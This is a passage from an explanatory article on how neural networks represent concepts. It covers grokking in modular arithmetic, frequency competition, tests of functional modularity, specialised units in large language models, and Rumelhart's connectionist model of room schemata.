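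All five of their main runs finished memorising after about 1,400 passes, but the later phases came at different times. Chughtai and colleagues found the same phases in a network that learned another group, where memorisation took about 2,000 passes and circuit formation lasted until about pass 87,000.

### The role of weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay probably drives both phases.

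*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay favours efficient circuits, which give confident answers with small weights. A stored list needs more weight for every pair added to it, whereas the addition algorithm needs about the same amount however many pairs there are, so with enough pairs weight decay favours the algorithm. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account correctly predicted semi-grokking, in which accuracy rises late and only partway, and ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability when training continues on too few examples.

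Nanda and colleagues' results for different moduli fit this account. Each network trained on 30 per cent of the pairs.

| Modulus | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 843 | No generalisation with the usual weight decay, grokking with five times as much |
| 113 | 3,831 | Grokking |
| 401 | 48,240 | Immediate generalisation |

The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. Networks trained on 10 per cent of the pairs modulo 401 never generalised, although that is about 16,080 pairs, four times as many as were enough modulo 113.

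Not every network stores examples before it generalises. In arithmetic modulo 113, networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent still hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes through the training data.

When Nanda and colleagues switched weight decay off, the excluded loss never rose, so the network apparently didn't begin to build the algorithm. When they used dropout instead of weight decay, at rates of 20 and 50 per cent, all the networks grokked. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, didn't lead to grokking at any of the three strengths they tried.

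Weight decay favours spreading a job over many weights because it penalises their squares. Four weights of 0.25 have the same total as one weight of 1, but their squares add up to 0.25 instead of 1. An L1 penalty gives no such advantage because it penalises absolute values, which add up to 1 either way. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty pushes the network to use fewer units and so blocks an algorithm that has to be spread out. They haven't tested this explanation separately. The comparison also isn't exact, because they applied the L1 penalty through the loss but weight decay directly to the weights.

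Explicit penalties may not always be necessary. Vimal Thilak and colleagues reported grokking without weight decay in networks whose training went through sudden instabilities. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these instabilities favour simpler solutions.

### Competition between frequencies

A unit's starting weights are random numbers, which contain a mixture of all the frequencies. After training, most units have only one frequency. He et al. explain this as a competition between frequencies within each unit. They call it a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which one remains.

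Each frequency is present in three sets of weights, which are those for a, for b, and to the answers. While the weights are small, a frequency grows in each set at a rate proportional to the product of its sizes in the other two. If all three sizes equal x and the phases match, x grows at a rate of x² in suitable units. A frequency with initial size x₀ then has size x₀ / (1 − x₀t) at time t.

| Time | Frequency that starts at 0.10 | Frequency that starts at 0.08 | Ratio |
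|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.38 | 26 |

A frequency that starts 25 per cent larger than another in size ends up far larger. By the formula, the larger one would reach infinite size at time 10 and the smaller one at time 12.5. In a real network, growth slows before then because the formula holds only for small weights.

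The phases match if the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. If they are off by some angle, the growth rate is multiplied by the cosine of that angle, while training also shifts the phases towards a match. If the larger frequency starts 120 degrees off, it shrinks at first, and its runaway growth comes at time 14.6, approximately, instead of 10. The smaller frequency then dominates if its phases match from the start.

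He and colleagues trained a 512-unit ReLU network on the complete addition table and observed single-frequency units. Their proof, however, covers networks with squared activations trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Grokking can't occur when a network trains on the complete table, because there are no unseen pairs. For networks that do grok, they describe a first stage in which the network memorises the training pairs through a disturbed version of the same competition between frequencies, followed by two stages in which weight decay removes noise and sharpens the frequencies. If this is right, the hidden layer may never go through a stage with a unit for each pair.

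*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), by the same researchers, extends the proof from modular addition to any finite group. In place of frequencies it uses irreducible representations, which are matrix representations that don't split into smaller ones. For modular addition, these are the frequencies. The paper proves that, with probability 1, each unit ends up with a single irreducible representation and its mirror image, as frequency 4 is the mirror image of frequency 3 modulo 7. If the representation consists of matrices rather than single numbers, the unit keeps only the simplest kind of matrix pattern, a single column multiplied by a single row.

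The theorem assumes squared activations, the complete table, and training that at first changes the direction of each unit's weights but not their overall size. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, each unit is equally likely to end up encoding any of the frequencies.

### A unit that settles on no frequency

A ReLU unit doesn't always end up with one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with a single ReLU unit, which trains on the complete table for a prime of at least 5 without weight decay. The claim in question was that, if the unit is on for at least one pair at the start, its weights will almost surely settle on a single frequency. Memana's counterexample works as follows:

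1. At the start the unit is on only for 0 + 0, and its weight to the answer 0 is negative.
2. The unit therefore lowers the score of the right answer. Training responds by reducing the weights from "a is 0" and "b is 0" until the unit switches off.
3. The unit is now off for every pair. It has no effect on any answer, so training stops changing it.

Its input weights are now the same for every number except 0, and such a spike contains all the frequencies equally.

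The same thing happens for a range of nearby starting weights, so the probability is above zero and the claim is false. For large p this probability is tiny, since random weights turn a unit on for about half of the pairs, not one in thousands. In a second construction, which Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and then checked, the unit stays on for one pair and memorises that entry of the table. Training can therefore produce a local unit for a single pair, at least when there are no other units.

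Memana refutes a claim about one ReLU unit, but not the theorems of He and colleagues, which assume squared activations. A unit with a squared activation has no range of inputs where it is off. The counterexample also doesn't conflict with their observations of a wide ReLU network, since a layer of 512 units can work well with a few dead ones. Memana leaves open what happens with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is never exactly 0, and doesn't cover the training method Adam or training on small batches.

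### Features that change while the loss is flat

In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the encoding changed while the training loss was flat and close to zero. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, from October 2026, shows that the encoding can also change while the loss is flat at a clearly positive level. The loss can stay positive even when the network gets every training pair right, because it also depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct answers.

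The main experiment used p = 31, one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, and 20 runs, each with new starting weights and new training pairs. Before the runs began, the researchers chose the period from update 4,500 to 12,000. In that period, training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and training loss varied by less than 8 per cent in every run, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent.

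They also tracked the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even an ideal network with squared activations reaches only 0.4, because unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b make up the other 60 per cent of the variation.

To test whether the hidden layer was already useful, the researchers fitted a separate set of output weights to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. These weights reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. A network's hidden layer can therefore contain a useful encoding before its own output weights can use it.

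The training method was unusual in that each update, apart from weight decay, had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights kept moving even when changing them barely affected the loss. The experiment shows that a network can learn while its loss stays flat, but not how often this happens with ordinary training methods. The paper's two theorems on the same effect also assume an unusual setup, in which the initial weights are specially constructed rather than random.

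### Why the competitors are waves

The competition explains how one frequency wins, but not why the competing patterns are waves rather than, say, spikes at single numbers. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for the reason in the statistics of the training data.

In the complete table, a alone gives no information about the answer, because every answer is equally likely. The useful information is how b and the answer are paired for a given a. When a is 1, the answer is one step beyond b, and when a is 2, it is two steps beyond. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, whereas shifting a spike from 3 to 4 produces a different pattern. To leading order, each frequency therefore grows or shrinks independently early in training. The derivation assumes small starting weights. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to XOR, another operation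 on pairs, and found the predicted frequency in their experiments.

Weight decay adds a threshold below which a frequency shrinks to zero instead of growing. If the decay rate in the earlier example is 0.09, the frequency that starts at 0.10 still grows, but the one that starts at 0.08 shrinks to zero. At a rate of 0.11, both shrink to zero and the unit becomes idle. In Wang and colleagues' networks, most units shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each close to a single frequency.

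These networks trained on 80 per cent of the table, and a tenth of the training pairs had random answers. The result depended heavily on the amount of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalises well |
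| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

In the second row, the network stores exceptions alongside a general algorithm. Swaroop's networks, by contrast, failed on unseen pairs when some of their training answers were wrong, perhaps because they were trained on only 30 per cent of the table.

Early in training, the loss on random answers fell faster than the loss on correct ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to repeated answers. In the correct table modulo 7, each answer occurs only once with a = 5. If random answers assign 0 to both 5 + 1 and 5 + 3, the network can improve on both by linking 5 to 0, without taking b into account. Memorising arbitrary pairs can therefore begin with weights that several pairs share.

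### Task, training method and starting weights

The waves come mainly from the task, because adding a given number shifts every number by the same amount. But the task alone doesn't require a network to use them. If training covered every pair, 49 of the pair units described earlier would be enough for the whole table modulo 7. Distributed encoding of numbers therefore also depends on a limited number of units, unseen pairs, or a training method that favours spreading the computation across units. Weight decay and dropout favoured this in Nanda and colleagues' transformers, but the L1 penalty did not.

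Each hidden unit has a single frequency mostly as a result of training. An output unit only needs the right sum over all hidden units, and hidden units with mixed frequencies could in principle produce that sum. A unit's frequency depends on its starting weights, so the same unit can have different frequencies in two training runs, even though both runs spread the number 5 over the whole layer.

The number of frequencies is harder to explain. If each of 512 units learns one of 56 frequencies at random, as the June theorem implies for a network with one hidden layer, each frequency gets about nine units, and the chance that any is missing is about half a per cent. Nanda and colleagues' main transformer also had 512 hidden units but used only five frequencies, so a larger hidden layer is not enough to produce more frequencies. The transformer also differed from the theorem's network in its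 learned embedding, attention layer, ReLU units, and use of weight decay and an incomplete table. The share of pairs used for training had no clear effect. Networks trained on 50, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the pairs used five, three, two and four frequencies, respectively. Nanda and colleagues list only one network for each share, so differences in starting weights could account for all the variation.

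## What makes a network modular

A network can be modular without encoding concepts locally, and vice versa, because modularity concerns how it divides its units among jobs, while local encoding concerns how it represents individual concepts. Hinton and colleagues described their codes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", because they expected a brain to have separate modules with distributed patterns inside each.

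Suppose a layer has one unit for each number and uses these units both to add numbers and to compare them. Removing the unit for 5 impairs both tasks. The layer encodes numbers locally, but it isn't modular because neither task has its own units. Now suppose that 40 units do the adding, another 40 do the comparing, and each group represents 5 as a pattern over all its units. This network is modular, although its code for numbers is distributed.

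### Connections, responses and damage

Researchers use "modular" in at least three ways. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups, which can be checked from the weights alone. Others look for selectivity, meaning groups of units that respond much more strongly during one task than during others. The strictest sense, functional modularity, requires a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse.

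Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but still recognise objects, and others show the reverse. The first group alone wouldn't show that the brain handles faces and objects separately, because faces could simply be harder to recognise, so that any damage affects them first. The second group rules this explanation out.

The three criteria can give different results for the same network. Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective units from an image network often did little harm, so selectivity doesn't guarantee that a function depends on those units. Saha and colleagues focus more on the opposite case, in which no unit is selective but two functions still occupy separate subspaces. They point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every unit in a layer without mixing them, just as the rotated code spread the concepts A to D over four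 units.

### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues therefore test for functional modularity at three levels:

1. At the level of units, each function has its own set of units.
2. At the level of rotations, each function has its own subspace, and the subspaces are at right angles. A rotation gives each one its own axes.
3. At the level of linear maps, the subspaces need not be at right angles. The map that separates them may stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, but it must be reversible.

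The levels are nested, because sorting units into groups is a special case of the second kind of map, which is a special case of the third. A limit on the condition number, which is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest, keeps the third kind of map from stretching too unevenly. A rotation has a condition number of 1.

Without the limit, a map could perfectly separate patterns that are almost identical. For example, the map y₁ = x₁ − 100x₂, y₂ = 100x₂ turns [1, 0] and [1, 0.01] into [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Its condition number is about 200, and a disturbance of only 0.01 in x₂ is enough to turn one pattern into the other.

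The researchers look for modules by training a map that divides the activations into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. The training rewards maps for which a weighted sum of each task's part gives that task's answers. They then ablate one part at every time step while the network continues to run.

Their index is based on how much accuracy falls on tasks A and B when either task's part of the network is missing. The fall on the task whose part is missing is the intended effect, and the fall on the other task is a side effect. The index is the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects, or 0 if that is negative.

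One experiment used ten recurrent networks, each with 256 units, that received noisy signals about motion and colour and a cue that indicated which to judge. A linear map gave these average accuracies:

| Part set to zero | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended effects are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The index can in principle reach 1, but each judgement here has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time and a perfect split that reduced each task to guessing would score only 0.37. Dividing the same networks by units or by rotation gave an index close to zero.

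These networks also show that a direction can carry information without being necessary for the task. The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal explained 77 per cent of its variation, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Networks trained on 11 tasks

In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks at once, including remembering a stimulus, matching categories and making decisions from weak evidence. All the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate on every task. The researchers first compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

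Earlier work had found clusters of specialised units in such networks when the units used softplus, but no clear clusters when they used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. The new networks differed in a similar way. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units varied at least three times as much during one of the two tasks as during the other, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network.

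| Division of the activity | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network isn't modular at all when judged by its individual units, since removing the units that seemed to belong to one task did too much damage to the other. A computer search for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. But with a rotation, the same network shows a clear double dissociation.

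The scores depend on how well the search for a map went. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation, yet the linear map found for the softplus network scored slightly lower. The search also started each linear map from a trained rotation and kept the best version, which gives linear maps an advantage over rotations. The increase from 0.37 to 0.47 is therefore weaker evidence than the increase from 0.00 to 0.37.

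Tasks that share a computation did not separate. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to compare them with a delay in between, the best index was 0.05 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh. Results were similar for a comparison that also required the network to ignore some of its input. This is expected, because damage to a shared comparison harms both tasks.

Saha and colleagues also studied trained image and language models. They looked for separate subspaces for an image's content and its artistic style, and for a sentence's meaning and its grammar. In the image model Swin-Base, they took each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. When they used a linear map to find the subspaces, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio fell to 7 with a rotation and 1.1 when they only sorted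 units. The three methods ranked similarly in most other image models, but none of them separated style from content much in the ResNet family. In the language model GPT-2 XL, rotations and linear maps clearly separated grammar from meaning, but sorting units barely did.

These experiments measured which items lie close together, although the paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation. The results show that a linear map can separate style from content, but not that the model would still recognise a cat after the style subspace was removed. The researchers name such a test as the natural next step.

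### Can a flexible map find modules anywhere?

A map with enough freedom might create the modules that it appears to discover. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. It works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, such as whether the first two inputs are equal.
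2. A reversible map turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold that variable.
3. The researcher runs the network on one input and copies those coordinates into a run on another input.
4. If the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would, the test counts as a success.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task, so we learn nothing about the network from finding one. The proof requires a few conditions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every answer can still be reached from every layer.

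Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to continue with "Juana". With a non-linear map, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. But the map mostly failed on names that weren't in its training data.

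It helps to restrict the map to rotations, which Sutter and colleagues call linear maps. With rotations, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

This result supports the level of rotations more directly than the level of linear maps, which have more freedom. For linear maps, Saha and colleagues ran controls on the motion and colour networks. The trained maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. These controls, together with the failure to separate overlapping tasks, make it unlikely that the linear maps created the modules.

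Ablation gives some further protection. An untrained network already performs at chance, so removing a subspace can't lower its accuracy much, and its index will be near zero whichever map is used. The nearest-neighbour tests on image and language models lack this protection, because a map may sort pictures by style even if the network never uses style. Shuffling the labels destroyed the separation in Swin-Base, so the map can't separate pictures by just any labels. But some of the maps for that model had condition numbers of around 10,000, about 50 times that of the map in the example above.

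Restricting the map therefore largely answers the objection when a linear map finds a double dissociation and the controls don't. It doesn't help with negative results, because a network might keep two functions apart along curved surfaces that no linear map can separate. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much freedom a map should have.

### Charging for long connections

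None of these maps is needed if training itself places each function in its own group of units. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, encourage this with a method called brain-inspired modular training. In a brain, long connections take up space and energy, whereas an ordinary artificial network pays nothing for them. The method adds this cost in three steps:

1. It gives every unit a position in space, with the units of each layer in a row.
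2. It adds a penalty to the training loss for every connection, equal to the connection's length times the absolute value of its weight. If two layers are 0.5 apart and length means vertical plus horizontal distance, a connection that also runs 1 to the side costs three times as much as a straight one with the same weight.
3. Every 200 training steps, it looks for pairs of units in the same layer whose exchange would shorten the connections. The units take their weights with them, so the network's output stays the same.

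The exchanges matter because ordinary training changes weights gradually and can get stuck with long connections that it can't remove in small steps.

When Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas that have no inputs in common, it split into two unconnected halves. This is the clearest case of a modular network, since the structure guarantees a double dissociation, meaning that cutting either half impairs only the formula it computes. Their training method usually reduces accuracy slightly, for example from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on handwritten digits.

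A network with two hidden layers, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs of numbers, reached 100 per cent accuracy on addition modulo 59. It represented each number as a learned list of 32 values. The penalty resembles the L1 penalty that prevented grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformers, but those were trained on only 30 per cent of the pairs.

The connections in the trained network form three parallel trees, A, B and C, that lead to the output. The numbers lie on circles in the values that feed trees A and B, and on a three-dimensional curve shaped like a bow tie in those that feed C. In earlier studies, researchers had to change axes to see such circles. Here the circles line up with individual units, probably because the penalty also applies to the learned values.

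| Tree removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A | 15.25% |
| B | 29.33% |
| C | 33.67% |

The large falls are consistent with each tree scoring every answer and the network needing all the scores to distinguish the right answer from the others. They fit less well with Liu and colleagues' comparison of the trees to voters whose majority decides the answer. If each of three voters usually chose the right answer, losing one would do little harm, because the other two would still agree.

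The number of trees changed with the random starting weights, and even changing those weights by about a millionth altered the connections nearest the output. Most of the networks had an odd number of trees, which the researchers take as support for majority voting. But adding scores works just as well with an even number.

They also trained a network on S4, the group of 24 ways to rearrange four objects. Only nine of its embedding units remained active. One has the value 1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, so it is a local code for a property, like the "even" unit for numbers. The other units have values close to 1, −1 or 0 and pick out subgroups or cosets.

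Liu and colleagues see the number of units, nine, as agreement with Chughtai and colleagues' matrix account, because S4 has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries. But the match may be a coincidence. In their appendix, the best linear conversion from the matrices to the learned values left an error of 56 per cent, and one of the nine units also encodes whether a permutation is odd or even, which is not an entry of the matrix.

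### Are frequency clusters modules?

The clusters in ordinary addition networks resemble modules in some ways. Each is selective for one frequency, and its output weights separate it from the others. But the network has only one task, and every cluster contributes to every sum, rather than one cluster handling 5 + 4 and another handling 3 + 6.

A double dissociation requires two functions, which we can define by the errors that each cluster prevents. With p = 7 and all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3.5 higher than every other answer. Removing one frequency from the scores reduces this gap by different amounts for different wrong answers.

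| Frequency removed | Lead over answers wrong by 1 | Lead over answers wrong by 2 | Lead over answers wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 3.12 | 2.28 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.60 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 3.12 | 2.28 |

Frequency 3 does most to rule out answers that are wrong by 1, and frequency 1 does most to rule out answers that are wrong by 3. This double dissociation is weak, because each removal reduces all three leads and the right answer still scores highest every time. An index based on accuracy would therefore be 0. The accuracies for the three trees don't show whether a real network behaves this way, because they don't include which wrong answers it gave.

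Frequency clusters can reasonably be called modules for computing positions on different circles. They are parallel parts of one calculation, so they are not modules for different tasks.

### Two operations in one task

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) gave a small transformer problems that combine looking up a variable with addition modulo 59. One such problem is c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?, where the model has to find the value of b and then add 19 to get 36. Other problems had two variables in the sum, or none.

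The researchers left about 30 per cent of the number pairs out of training, whether the numbers were written directly or assigned to variables. If the pair 1 and 3 was left out, for example, so was c + 3 with c = 1. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum. The network still correctly answered 99.4 per cent of problems with unseen pairs and 99.6 per cent of those with variables in new positions.

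It does so by using the same adder for variables and plain numbers:

1. In the first layer, attention links each assigned number to its variable. It also copies the two items in the sum to the equals sign.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign uses those copies to find the matching assignments and collects the numbers stored there. If the sum already contains plain numbers, it collects them directly.
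3. The hidden units receive the two numbers and add them with waves, as in earlier addition networks.

The activity just before the hidden units is nearly the same whether the network adds 3 and 4 or two variables with those values. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adder and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it was right 99.94 per cent of the time.

The two operations also develop at different times. The network learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps. Accuracy on problems with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when attention began to match variables with their assignments. After step 14,500, the network learned to handle one variable in a position it had never seen in training. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, though a second run showed similar jumps at other times.

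These findings show two parts with different jobs, but not a double dissociation. Damaging the part that matches variables should impair only sums with variables, while damaging the adder should impair all sums, since every problem ends in addition. Saha and colleagues found an index near zero for a similar pair of tasks, a comparison with and without a delay. Including problems whose answer is just the value of b would allow a fair test, because a network with a damaged adder should still be able to solve them.

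### Specialised units in large language models

In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues reported in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that six models with 24 to 123 billion weights keep grammar apart from arithmetic, though nobody designed them to. They used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each of these four domains corresponds to a separate network of regions in the human brain.

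Every task consists of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave each hidden unit a score that estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the unit took its value from the other problem. The score is the difference between the unit's activations on the two problems, multiplied by the rate at which a small change in activation shifts the preference. If the activations differ by 2 and the rate is 0.3, the score is 0.6.

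They kept the top 0.1 per cent of units for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

The scores are only estimates, so the researchers then replaced the activations of each task's top units with those from the other problem in the pair and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

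| Domain of the changed units | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation between domains at the level of units, and replacing the activations with zeros or averages gave similar results. It is consistent with the finding that sorting units barely separates grammar from meaning in GPT-2 XL, because Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in the same domain and looked for much broader divisions.

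The units for different domains mostly lie in the same middle and late layers, so the domains don't occupy separate blocks of the network. Only language units are common in the early layers. Even within a domain, most of one task's top units aren't top units for another task. Some of the overlap comes from very similar tasks, such as the same kind of arithmetic in digits and in words.

Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, which could produce overlap without shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an older model that represents word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. In the larger models, similarity between the prompts didn't fully account for the overlap either. The comparison with the brain is less certain, because nobody has recorded brain activity during many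 of these tasks.

Han and colleagues suggest that units specialise because this reduces interference. A detective novel may require a model to parse sentences, infer motives and work out a bullet's path at the same time, and separate units keep these computations from disrupting one another. They also let the model learn about one domain without overwriting what it learned about another. Bowers and colleagues tested a similar explanation for letter units by varying how many words a network had to hold at once. The corresponding experiment on large language models would vary how often a model needs several kinds of reasoning for the same text.

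## Whether modules correspond to conceptual schemata

A schema is a general knowledge structure for a kind of thing or situation, such as a kitchen. It has slots, like one for the room's size, and a slot can have a default value that we assume until we learn otherwise. Someone who hears about a friend's new kitchen will assume it has a sink, even if nobody mentions one. People also reuse the same schema for every kitchen they enter. Modules can be reusable parts of a network, so they are an obvious place to look for schemata, but a module can perform one function without having slots or default values.

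*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, 1986) traces the idea of a schema to Immanuel Kant and the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett used the term in 1932, but most experimental psychologists found it too vague until the mid-1970s, when researchers began to write schemata as computer programs. In 1975 Marvin Minsky complained that most theories built thought out of pieces too small and unstructured to explain common sense, and he proposed larger structures called frames, with slots and explicit default values. Two years later, David Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony added that the default values should depend on one another. If we learn that a kitchen has six ovens, we should also change our guess about its size. According to the 1986 paper, nobody had managed to build this dependence into a program.

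There are at least three views of where a network might keep its kitchen schema:

- **A unit.** One unit detects kitchens, and its activation shows how well the input fits.
- **A module.** A group of units or a subspace holds what the network knows about kitchens. Removing it should damage that knowledge and spare knowledge of bedrooms.
- **A stable state.** The schema is a pattern of activity that the whole network settles into when it receives evidence of a kitchen. Between kitchens, only the weights remain.

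Rumelhart and colleagues rejected the view that a single unit is a schema. A unit has no slots, default values or internal structure, and they expected units to stand for much simpler things than rooms or restaurants. Yona and colleagues found units for people and places in language models, which weakens the argument about simplicity. Their finding doesn't affect the argument about slots, because one activation can hardly hold separate values for a kitchen's size, stove and curtains.

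### A network that furnishes rooms

To show how a stable state can act as a schema, Rumelhart and colleagues asked two people to imagine an office and say which of 40 descriptors applied to it. The descriptors included "ceiling", "desk", "sofa", "oven" and "very small". They repeated this for a living room, kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, then started again with another office, until they had 16 judgments of every descriptor for each room type. They describe this as a quick way to get usable data, not a formal experiment, and they altered the data slightly to emphasise certain points.

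The network has one unit per descriptor. Instead of training it, they calculated the weight between each pair of units from how often the two descriptors occurred together in the 80 imagined rooms:

weight = ln [(share of rooms with both × share with neither) / (share with only the first × share with only the second)]

If 15 rooms have both an oven and a refrigerator, 63 have neither, one has only an oven and one has only a refrigerator, the weight between the two descriptors' units is ln(15 × 63), or 6.9. If one room has both an oven and a bed, 47 have neither, 16 have only an oven and 16 have only a bed, the weight is ln(47/256), or −1.7. The weight is 0 when two descriptors occur independently. Each unit also has a constant input, its bias, which is negative for descriptors that are usually absent.

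The researchers run the network by clamping one or more units, which means holding them at 1. The other units then update one at a time until the activity stops changing. A unit's activation moves towards 1 if its total input is positive and towards 0 otherwise.

The goodness function measures how well a state fits the weights. For each pair of units, we multiply the two activations by the weight between them. We add up these products, then add each unit's activation times its bias. For example, a network might have three units with biases of −1, a weight of 3 between "oven" and "refrigerator", and weights of −2 between "bed" and each of the others. If each unit is fully on or off, clamping "oven" leaves four possible states.

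| Units that are on | Goodness |
|---|---|
| Oven | −1 |
| Oven and refrigerator | 1 |
| Oven and bed | −4 |
| All three | −4 |

Turning on "refrigerator" raises the goodness by 2, which is that unit's total input (3 − 1). Each unit therefore increases the goodness of the whole state by following its own input. John Hopfield had shown in 1982 that this holds whenever connections have the same weight in both directions and units update one at a time. The network then always climbs towards a peak of goodness, though not necessarily the highest one.

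With "oven" and "ceiling" clamped on, the full network ended up with 15 descriptors on, having added walls, a window, drapes, a telephone, a clock, a coffee cup, a stove, a sink, a refrigerator, a toaster, a cupboard, a coffeepot and the size "small". Forty on/off units have about a trillion possible states, but when the researchers started the network from one descriptor, it always settled into one of five states, one for each type of room.

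The five size descriptors act as a slot, because each inhibits the others. The default is "small" for a kitchen, "medium" for a bedroom and "very large" for a living room. When the researchers clamped both "bed" and "sofa", the network produced a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The bedroom's default size had changed with the furniture, as Rumelhart and Ortony had wanted.

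A schema can also contain smaller schemata. The default office has no window and no drapes. Adding just one of them lowers the goodness considerably, but adding both lowers it only slightly, so the pair works as a small window schema that may be present or absent.

Rumelhart and colleagues conclude that "schemata are not things." The network stores only connection strengths, so nothing in its memory corresponds closely to a kitchen schema. They replace stored schemata with coalitions, groups of units that tend to activate one another and inhibit the same competing units. On their account, a coalition is the closest thing to a schema, and a stable state combines several active coalitions. The tighter the coalition, the more rigid the schema it resembles, so nobody has to decide exactly which facts belong to a schema.

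A tight coalition can also resemble a module. The units for stove, oven, toaster and refrigerator are probably off in the other four default rooms, so removing them would damage the kitchen state and leave the others largely intact. But the telephone and clock units belong to several rooms, and no boundary separates the kitchen coalition from the rest. Whether the kitchen coalition counts as a module depends on how much overlap we allow.

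The room network has no hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues chose what all 40 units stand for, so the code is local for the descriptors and distributed for the room types. They accept that larger problems would require hidden units to hold coalitions together, but insist that no such unit should be mistaken for a schema. The demonstration shows that a network can have slots and default values without a unit for each schema. It doesn't establish their claim about hidden units, because it doesn't show what training produces in a hidden layer.

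### Categories in trained hidden layers

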